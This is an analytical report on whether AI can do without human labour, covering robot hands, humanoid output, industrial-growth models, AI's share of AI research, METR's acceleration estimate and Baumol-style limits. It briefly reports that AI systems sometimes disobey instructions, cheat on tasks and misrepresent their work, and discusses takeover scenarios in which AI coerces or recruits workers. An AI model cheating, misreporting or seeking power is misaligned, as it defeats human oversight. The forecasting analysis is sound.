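The case against robot bodies is strongest for hands. Rodney Brooks, who has spent decades building robots, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, makes this case in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. A Swedish laboratory filmed a woman take a match from a box and light it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled, dropped matches and needed about four times as long, although she could still see what she was doing and feel the rest of her hand.

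Brooks then explains why more training data may not solve the problem. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already had good ways of recording and transmitting them, but nobody has an equivalent for touch. Companies such as Figure and Tesla have trained robots on videos of people at work, which show where the fingers go but not how hard they press. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

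Hardware has improved since, but not enough to refute him. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) reports that some robot hands have up to 27 independent movements, slightly more than a human hand, and that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip. But no robot hand combines human flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability, and no company has made such tiny sensors survive heavy use.

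Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that machines don't need human hands. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robot arms. If a machine can do skilled work when a person controls it, it lacks only the ability to control itself. Factories could also be adapted to machines, for instance by fixing tools directly to robot arms so that the arms don't need fingers.

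The hook is a good example, although its wearer feels the pull of the cable and has a lifetime's experience of how objects behave. The example suggests that Brooks's argument works better against a robot that takes over a person's job unchanged than against automation in general. Lee himself allowed that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs. But somebody would have to refit those machines, which favours Lee's dates over Cotra's.

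### Robots at work in 2026

Manufacturers are making more humanoids, but nobody knows exactly how many. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives one research firm's count of 19,100 and another's of more than 22,000, the latter nearly four times the figure a year earlier. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that a third firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that claims over 40,000 from China alone.

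Suppose 50,000 robots are built in 2026 and output doubles every year. The total ever built would pass 100 million in 2036, or in 2032 if output quadrupled every year instead. Numbers alone therefore do not rule out Cotra's ten years, provided that output keeps growing this fast for so long and the robots last.

The robots' abilities are less impressive. Maxam (2026) reports in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* that the robots' success rate on their tasks at Xiaomi's electric-car factory rose from 90.2 per cent in March to 98 per cent by July. That is fast progress, but a robot that attempts one task a minute and fails at 2 per cent of them will still fail nine or ten times in an eight-hour shift. If a repair takes fifty steps and each succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the robot will complete all fifty without an error only about a third of the time.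 In November two of Xiaomi's humanoids sorted parts for a full shift with no reported malfunction, though the company would not say how many parts they sorted.

That detail comes from *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026), which also describes a more informative trial. The Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT had six humanoid robots work for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store. Four finished, one could not cope with stocking shelves, and another walked out of the shop after meeting a full rubbish bin it couldn't get around. Together they handled 1,730 tasks, or roughly 12 to 18 an hour for each working robot.

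Car makers report similar limits. BMW has tried a humanoid at its South Carolina plant and found it slower than its human workers, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). In the same article, Ben Armstrong of MIT says humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" because simpler machines do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. His objection applies to humanoids more than to automation in general, because a self-sufficient AI could use any mixture of arms, wheels and legs that did the work.

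Shipments are a poor measure of progress, since a robot may sit unused in a warehouse or be operated remotely. *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments* (O'Shei, 2026) explains a better measure proposed by AGIBOT, which multiplies the number of active robots by the hours each works unaided and by its output relative to a person's. By that measure, 1,000 robots that each work ten hours a day at half human speed do as much as 500 that work ten hours at full human speed. If companies published these figures honestly, outsiders could track the growth of machine labour directly.

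### The last 1 per cent

In the Asterisk debate, Lee expected most automation to do only part of a job. A specialised robot bolted to the floor can do 90 per cent of a task cheaply, and the factory hires somebody to bring it parts and repair it. As robots improve, the human share may fall to 5 per cent or 1 per cent, but it is hard to predict when it will reach zero. Ten years ago, the robotaxi company Waymo's software handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly, and forecasters could not tell how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

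The tasks that robots cannot do are also scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1 per cent of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee thought not, because telephone poles, crawl spaces and logging sites would each need somebody nearby.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI population. Nobody has worked out the figure properly, and she would like someone to estimate it and track it over time. If it is 30 million, automating 99 per cent of their work would still leave enough work for 300,000 people, much of it in places where there is too little to fill a day. AI would still be far from able to sustain itself without people, although that much automation would already be an enormous change for everybody else.

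Lee and Cotra would look for different signs of progress. Lee regards general-purpose humanoids as the best early warning, because specialised machines tend to leave some of the work to a person. Cotra would be almost as impressed by specialised machines if they took over more and more of the work of making chips and generating power. Both would count better robot hands and lower repair costs as evidence of progress.

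### Know-how in chip plants

Chip fabrication is probably the hardest link, though wafer handling is already highly automated. In a modern plant, overhead vehicles carry wafers in sealed boxes from machine to machine, and people seldom touch them. Yet TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had more than 70,000 employees at the end of 2023, including its engineers and researchers. Lee supposed that machines already did most of the routine work and that people stayed on because equipment breaks and someone with very specific knowledge has to fix it, often at night. Neither debater had figures for how much of the work machines do, and Cotra suggested a research project to measure it.

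Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and the textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers have tacit knowledge, such as which settings keep a particular machine from spoiling its wafers. Heninger makes the same point about the whole supply chain, where each step has only a few key companies and engineers learn by apprenticeship.

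Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee was unsure about the profits, since replacing workers saves their wages but may not make a plant run faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that a shortage of trained people seems to hold back new plants in America. If so, an AI that had learned the work would be worth far more than the wages it saved.

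The thought experiment supports Heninger better than it supports Lee's fifty years. It removes the experts overnight, whereas in Cotra's forecast they spend years working alongside the systems that learn from them. But trial and error in a chip plant is slow, because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps over several months and an early mistake may not show until the end.

### Routes without robots

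Cotra also thinks a superintelligent AI might skip most of the industrial chain by directing people and robots in a laboratory to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January post, she imagines bacteria-like machines that double in number within hours and use common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

Bacteria show that matter can maintain and reproduce itself, but not that anybody can design a version that runs an AI. Lee also thinks that matching some abilities of living things, such as healing a cut finger, may require a technology quite unlike steel and plastic, but he expects it to take decades to develop. People have built aeroplanes that outperform birds in many ways, but still cannot build a bird that lands on a branch. In his 2023 essay for Understanding AI, Lee cited a major scientific review from 2006, which found that nobody could reliably predict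 whether machines that assemble objects atom by atom were feasible. He saw no meaningful progress since then. Computer chips are the one nanoscale technology that has advanced enormously, and making them requires factories that cost billions of dollars.

This route would make evidence about robot hands and mines irrelevant to the forecasts. It also makes Cotra's ten-year estimate hard to test, because the laboratory work would begin only after superintelligence existed, and little that happens before then could count against the estimate.

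### The industrial explosion

Lee and Cotra mainly disagree about when machines could do without people, but other researchers have asked how fast the machines would multiply after that. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) predict an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained increase in the rate of industrial growth. Until now machines and people have been complements, so a shortage of workers has limited output. If robots can do nearly all skilled physical work, factories can make robots that build more factories, and the shortage no longer limits output.

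MacAskill and Moorhouse base their simplest estimate on construction times. A new power station or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, not counting permits, and Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in ten months. If automated factories could build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three-quarters of them did this while the rest made other goods, the number of factories would grow by a factor of 1.75 every two years, doubling about every two and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that doubling times could eventually fall to months, and they cite living things as evidence that days or weeks are possible.

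Binder, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses much better data. *Input-output tables* record what every industry buys from every other, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder used the 2017 American tables, which cover 402 industries, to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if robots and chips replaced its workers. The method goes back to the economist Wassily Leontief and to von Neumann.

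An economy with a single industry is enough to show the idea. Let *a* be the share of output that production uses up as materials and energy, *b* the stock of equipment needed for each unit of yearly output, *d* the share of equipment that wears out each year, and *s* the share of the remaining output that goes into new equipment. The growth rate *g* is then

*g* = *s* × (1 − *a*) / *b* − *d*

With invented values of 0.5 for *a*, 0.6 for *b* and 0.1 for *d*, an economy that reinvests everything (*s* = 1) grows at about 73 per cent a year and doubles in about fifteen months. If it reinvests only a fifth, growth falls to about 7 per cent and the economy takes nearly eleven years to double. Reinvestment is also Binder's main explanation for the difference between his automated economy and ours. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be no workers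 for many more factories.

His real calculation gives a doubling time of roughly one year. Other assumptions change it less than one might expect:

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested, 2017 production methods | about 1 year |
| Delays for construction included | well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Fossil fuels replaced by solar, batteries and nuclear power | closer to 2 years than 1 |

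The start would be slower, because hardly any autonomous robots exist and machine tools are scarce. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first generation of capable robots.

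Binder answers Lee's point about the last 1 per cent. If people must still do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen can move to it, so production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of labour. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that the released workers can do the remaining jobs and will go where those jobs are. It also depends heavily on the fraction of tasks that people must still do, since output can grow only fourfold if that fraction is one in four.

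These estimates all assume that AI can already do the work. Binder argues that any system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs demand spatial reasoning and real-time control. Brooks and Newman would dispute that, and the robot that left the shop gives them some support. The tables don't help settle this, because they record how many dollars' worth of machining goes into an aircraft but not what a machinist knows. The yearly doubling is therefore a plausible estimate of how fast a fully automated economy could grow, but not evidence that such an economy is near.

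### What self-sufficiency is needed for

The physical half of the labour argument is quite strong as a claim about the next few years. Machines cannot keep their own power on today, and ten years looks optimistic for automating the entire supply chain from quartz to robots. But this is compatible with a forecast of fast takeoff, because AI research could speed up greatly while paid workers kept running the power stations and chip plants.

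Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which AI can feed back into its own progress: improving AI software, improving chip technology, and helping to produce more chips. The delays differ greatly, because more chips require new factories, while better software can run on the chips a company already has. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* therefore describes the software loop with the number of chips held constant, which would still require electricians but not more of them.

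Lee accepted much of this in 2023. He found it "entirely plausible" that millions of copies of an AI would improve their own code and dramatically speed up AI progress. But he rejected the idea that the resulting AI would take over the world within months, because that would require control of physical things.

An AI could outlive humanity only if it were self-sufficient, so an AI that killed everyone before then would also destroy itself. Physical growth through many doublings also requires near self-sufficiency, because human labour would otherwise become the limit again. A takeover might require much less. Cotra thinks AI systems could hold power while people still did essential physical work for them, so she wants to know how many people that work would require. Nobody could secretly coerce or recruit tens of millions of workers, but a few thousand might be manageable.

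## How much AI research still depends on people

The labour argument also concerns know-how and judgement, and the best place to test that half of it is AI research itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think companies may well automate this work before most other kinds. It is digital, a program can score many of its results, and AI companies have both a strong motive to automate it and detailed records of how their staff do it. (The paper's many co-authors include the chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.)

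A typical AI research project involves choosing a question, writing code to test an idea, running the experiment on a cluster of chips and judging whether the result means anything. Models also need training data, which has to be made. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and running many of the experiments. People still chose most of the questions, and people and AI both judged results and made data.

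### Coding and experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code accepted into the company's main codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. OpenAI also says coding agents are reshaping its researchers' daily work, in an account that the programmer Willison (2026) describes on his blog.

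The agents can now handle some vague problems in addition to routine ones. When an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting after another and found the obscure option responsible in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded, and it may have been too lenient.

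Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 the best Claude model made the code about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they do not mean that Anthropic can train real models 52 times faster. But the exercise does allow a fair comparison with a person, and Mythos Preview did much better.

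In a larger project in April 2026, researchers studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of this gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

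Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, tries to measure what share of all the company's research and development is done by AI. Chan and colleagues report that the share AI completed with just high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in only five months, from March to August. The headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts "leads" in quotation marks, which seems right because a person supervising at a high level may still decide what the work is for.

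### Why a share of code is not a share of progress

Suppose a researcher spends 40 of every 100 hours writing code, and AI takes over all the coding, cutting those 40 hours to zero. The rest of the job still takes 60 hours, so the researcher finishes the whole job only about 1.7 times as fast.

The amount of code is no better as a measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic that much labour, because no one would have spent so long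 on them without Claude.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has tried to estimate what the eightfold figure means for research output. Kwa (2026) finds that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is open to doubt. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code is now about as good as their own, but people still have to review it, and this has become a new bottleneck at the company.

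A controlled trial avoids these problems by choosing at random which tasks a programmer may do with AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on software projects they knew well. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. The slowdown result is now out of date, because the tools of early 2025 could not work alone for hours. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

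METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a second, larger trial that began in August 2025. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks about 18 per cent sooner with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent sooner. Both results were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. They also probably underestimate the speedup, because many developers had come to dislike working without AI and withheld the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. METR decided to redesign the experiment. Such trials get harder to run as AI gets more useful, because fewer programmers will agree to work without it.

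The remaining evidence comes from surveys. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce with no AI at all, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey by the company for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and thought it provided little evidence about risk. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reads the claim literally, as saying that AI helps as much as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings at four times the normal speed, and calls this very unlikely.

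### Measuring the models instead of the staff

If AI is speeding up research, the resulting models should be improving faster. METR looked for this from inside Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the method. METR staff, equal to about two and a half people working full time, spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment. For its main estimate it used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale, and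 compared the rise since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025. The answer depends a good deal on the choice of data:

| Analysis | Rate of progress compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because the index understated how good Anthropic's older models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

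METR also guesses that AI is responsible for a majority of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The public cannot check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Public evidence therefore supports the claim that progress has sped up much better than the claim that AI is the main cause.

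In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced *reasoning models*, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration of the whole field to April 2024. Nobody credited that acceleration to coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

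This explanation fits the timing well and is partly consistent with METR's view that other causes contributed in late 2025. The two accounts differ on why progress has stayed fast since. A better training method and a more productive workforce could produce the same curve, so the published scores are not enough to tell which is responsible.

Anthropic may instead have made one large jump with Mythos and then returned to its earlier rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this was a reasonable interpretation when METR's data covered only public models, but not after METR added unreleased ones. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the LessWrong forum, fitted a compromise in which a jump at Mythos is followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

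Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In the public version of an August 2026 document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put the figure just below 2 and called it plausible that the true one was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both estimates rest on Anthropic's data, so they are not independent, but they surprised some well-informed forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

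### From faster models to faster researchers

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work researchers do. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more is needed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute and partly because researchers find better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, any speedup in overall progress has to come from the methods. For instance, if better methods used to supply half of all progress, they must advance three times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

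Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the rate then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so even more labour is needed. Her very uncertain estimate is about ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic employees informally report about twelve times.

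The agreement between the two numbers is less impressive than it seems. METR's trials give good reason to distrust people's reports of their own speed, and Cotra got her figure by squaring an uncertain estimate. If methods were advancing only 1.5 times as fast, the same formula would give 2.25 times the labour, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. Still, her reasoning explains how staff could report enormous gains while the models improve only twice as fast.

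### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of evidence. During *pretraining*, the first and usually the longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers also express this as *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure companies could share when they agree on safety standards.

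The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 14 per cent a year after it.

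A steady increase in compute would not explain a loss curve that bends downwards. Under the usual scaling laws, each further cut in loss takes a larger increase in compute than the last, so the curve should flatten. A company needs a sharp increase in compute, better methods or both to bend it downwards.

OpenAI may have had a backlog of ideas and spare chips without much help from AI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, notes that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI could then have used chips it already had for several larger training runs in quick succession. In gw's view, anyone who credits automated research for the fall in loss must first rule out this explanation. Nobody has yet done so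 publicly. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog and spare chips, whereas a speed-up driven by AI researchers could continue.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December but stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which can make a large difference to capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Loss can also change sharply without a similar change in capability scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note on why two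 general capability indexes do not show the sharp change in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls therefore does not mean that AI is progressing seven times as fast, and it is weak evidence about who did the research.

### Research taste

Anthropic describes the remaining human advantage as research taste, the ability to judge which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. To try to measure a small part of this, its researchers collected 129 moments from real work at which a person had taken a wrong turn, showed various models everything up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, chose between the model's suggestion and the person's. The best Claude model's suggestion beat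 the person's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and its successor's did so 64 per cent of the time by April 2026.

The person had chosen badly at these moments. In a second set of 127 moments, where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A model that does well on the first set could save a researcher from many mistakes, but the second set suggests that it would make a good researcher's decisions worse if it took them over. Both tests also concern the next step in an investigation that somebody else has begun. Choosing what to investigate is harder to do and to score.

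Anthropic argues that AI's poor research taste may matter less than it seems to. Really new ideas, such as the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this work well. The argument is plausible, and Greenblatt reached much the same conclusion about unexciting work. But it only shows that AI with poor taste can speed up a research programme that people direct. Without that direction, the same AI might spend its time on the wrong things.

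### Debugging and everyday work

Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Results on a fixed set of tasks include failures as well as successes, whereas the story of the crashing training jobs shows only what AI can do when things go well. The paper also says that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so people have to step in.

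In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried six models on real tasks from its own work. Epoch's *Our latest work* reports that none of them met the institute's standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on its capability index. Epoch's work differs from building models, but it is also research about AI done at a computer. High scores evidently do not yet mean that a model can work to the standard of an employee. The scores will also not be a reliable guide for much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

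### Data that people make

AI companies have trained their models largely on internet text and on demonstrations by experts, who write out good answers to hard questions. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Experts may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that is better at the job than they are.

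Automatic checking has already reduced the need for such demonstrations in mathematics and programming. It also suits AI research, since an agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the result improves. Feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive. Human-made data is therefore likely to remain important for AI that has to be good at many things, but it may not limit AI that only has to be good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues draw this distinction between broad and narrow ability.

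### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, thinks human judgement will remain the limit on AI research. He expects each addition of agents and compute to bring more waste and repetition. He calls this "lossy self-improvement" and predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

His main reason is that agents are good at improving one number at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He also remembers enthusiasts making a similar promise about "AutoML", software that searches for better model designs, when he was a doctoral student. They expected it to transform the field, but it never changed his job.

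Lambert also doubts that companies can make good use of huge numbers of agents. One researcher can direct three or four productively, and some people can manage thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas. Executives will still decide which projects get expensive compute, though he considers this a minor obstacle.

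In the project on weak supervisors, the agents thought of their own experiments and shared what they found, which is some evidence against the second point. METR's assessment is relevant to the whole argument because, according to Lorica's article, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so it is hard to know how much to rely on it.

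A doubling of the pace is consistent with Lambert's forecast, since he expected at least a year of rapid progress. It also occurred on well-specified tasks, where he thought AI would help most. He would be wrong if the pace kept rising. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's progress changed once, from a straight line to a steeper one, Lambert's forecast fits the data so far. But one year of data is too little to distinguish a steeper line from the beginning of a curve.

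### Close to adequacy, short of parity

Parts of AI research have already reached adequacy, the first of Cotra's stages, in which machines alone can produce at least something. Given chips and a program to speed up, Claude can find improvements that no person suggested, and Claude agents could probably keep finding them for a while if everyone at Anthropic left tomorrow. But research also requires noticing when a goal is no longer useful and choosing a better one, and nobody has shown that AI can keep doing this for months without help. The field as a whole is therefore probably close to adequacy, and may already have reached it in a minimal sense.

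AI has almost certainly not reached parity, the point at which machines alone would achieve more than people alone. Under Cotra's assumptions, if AI has multiplied research labour by ten, removing it would cut the rate of discovery by a factor of roughly the square root of ten, to about a third of today's rate. To reach parity, machines would therefore have to sustain more than a third of today's rate with nobody choosing the problems, writing the scoring rules or rescuing failed projects. The 26 per cent of work that Claude leads is nowhere near enough evidence that they could, because people still supervise that work and do much of the rest.

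Premise 3 of the labour argument, that machines cannot supply all the know-how and judgement themselves, is therefore true of AI research at the end of 2026. But it does not follow that AI progress must keep to the pace of human work. If METR is even roughly right, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, even though its staff are indispensable. Chan and colleagues think the gains are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

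## The economics of automating most tasks but not all

Economists have studied the effects of automating some tasks but not others since the 1960s. Their models suggest that when some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows, but perhaps only after output has risen a hundredfold or more. AI development raises a similar problem. If Anthropic's models can improve twice as fast while people still choose the problems and review the code, it is unclear how much faster they could improve before the human work held them back.

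### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that musicians' pay kept rising although they were not becoming more productive. A Schubert quartet takes four players about as long today as it did in the 1820s. Factory workers produced and earned more each year, and orchestras had to raise pay to stop their players leaving for other jobs. Concerts therefore became more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and also see it in teaching and nursing.

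Baumol's cost disease slows overall growth when fast-improving and slow-improving activities are complements. In an invented example, half the cost of a product is machine work and half is hand work, and customers need both in fixed proportions. Machine work becomes 10 per cent more productive every year, while hand work never improves. In the first year, output from the same resources grows by nearly 5 per cent. After thirty years, machine work is 17 times as productive but makes up only about 5 per cent of the cost, so growth has fallen to half a per cent a year. Output can never more than double, because each unit still needs the same amount of hand work.

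Computers seem to have followed this pattern. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) show that information technology's share of American business income peaked at about 4.3 per cent around 2000 and is now about 3 per cent. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it as it got cheaper that its share would have risen.

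### How high the ceiling is

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, production consists of many tasks. Machines do a growing share of them, people do the rest, and the tasks are complements (the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1). Aghion and his co-authors concluded that the tasks left to people could limit growth however good the machines became, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research.

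The remaining human tasks put a ceiling on output. Let α be the share of tasks that machines can do and *L* the amount of human labour, all of which moves to the tasks that machines cannot do. Even with unlimited machine input, as Tadepalli (2026) proves in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, output cannot exceed

*L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When σ = 0.5, each task causes a delay equal to 1 divided by the work that goes into it, and output equals 1 divided by the average delay. With *L* = 1 spread evenly over all the tasks, every delay is 1 and output is 1. If machines take over 90 per cent of the tasks and can do them without limit, the delays from those tasks disappear. The workers move to the remaining 10 per cent, where each task gets ten times as much labour as before and causes a delay of 0.1. The average delay over all tasks is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and output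 is 100.

If the workers had stayed where they were, output would have reached only 10. If σ is close to 0, output equals the amount of the scarcest task, so only moving the workers raises it, and the ceiling is again 10. Binder's estimate that production could grow twentyfold if people kept one task in twenty matches this cautious case.

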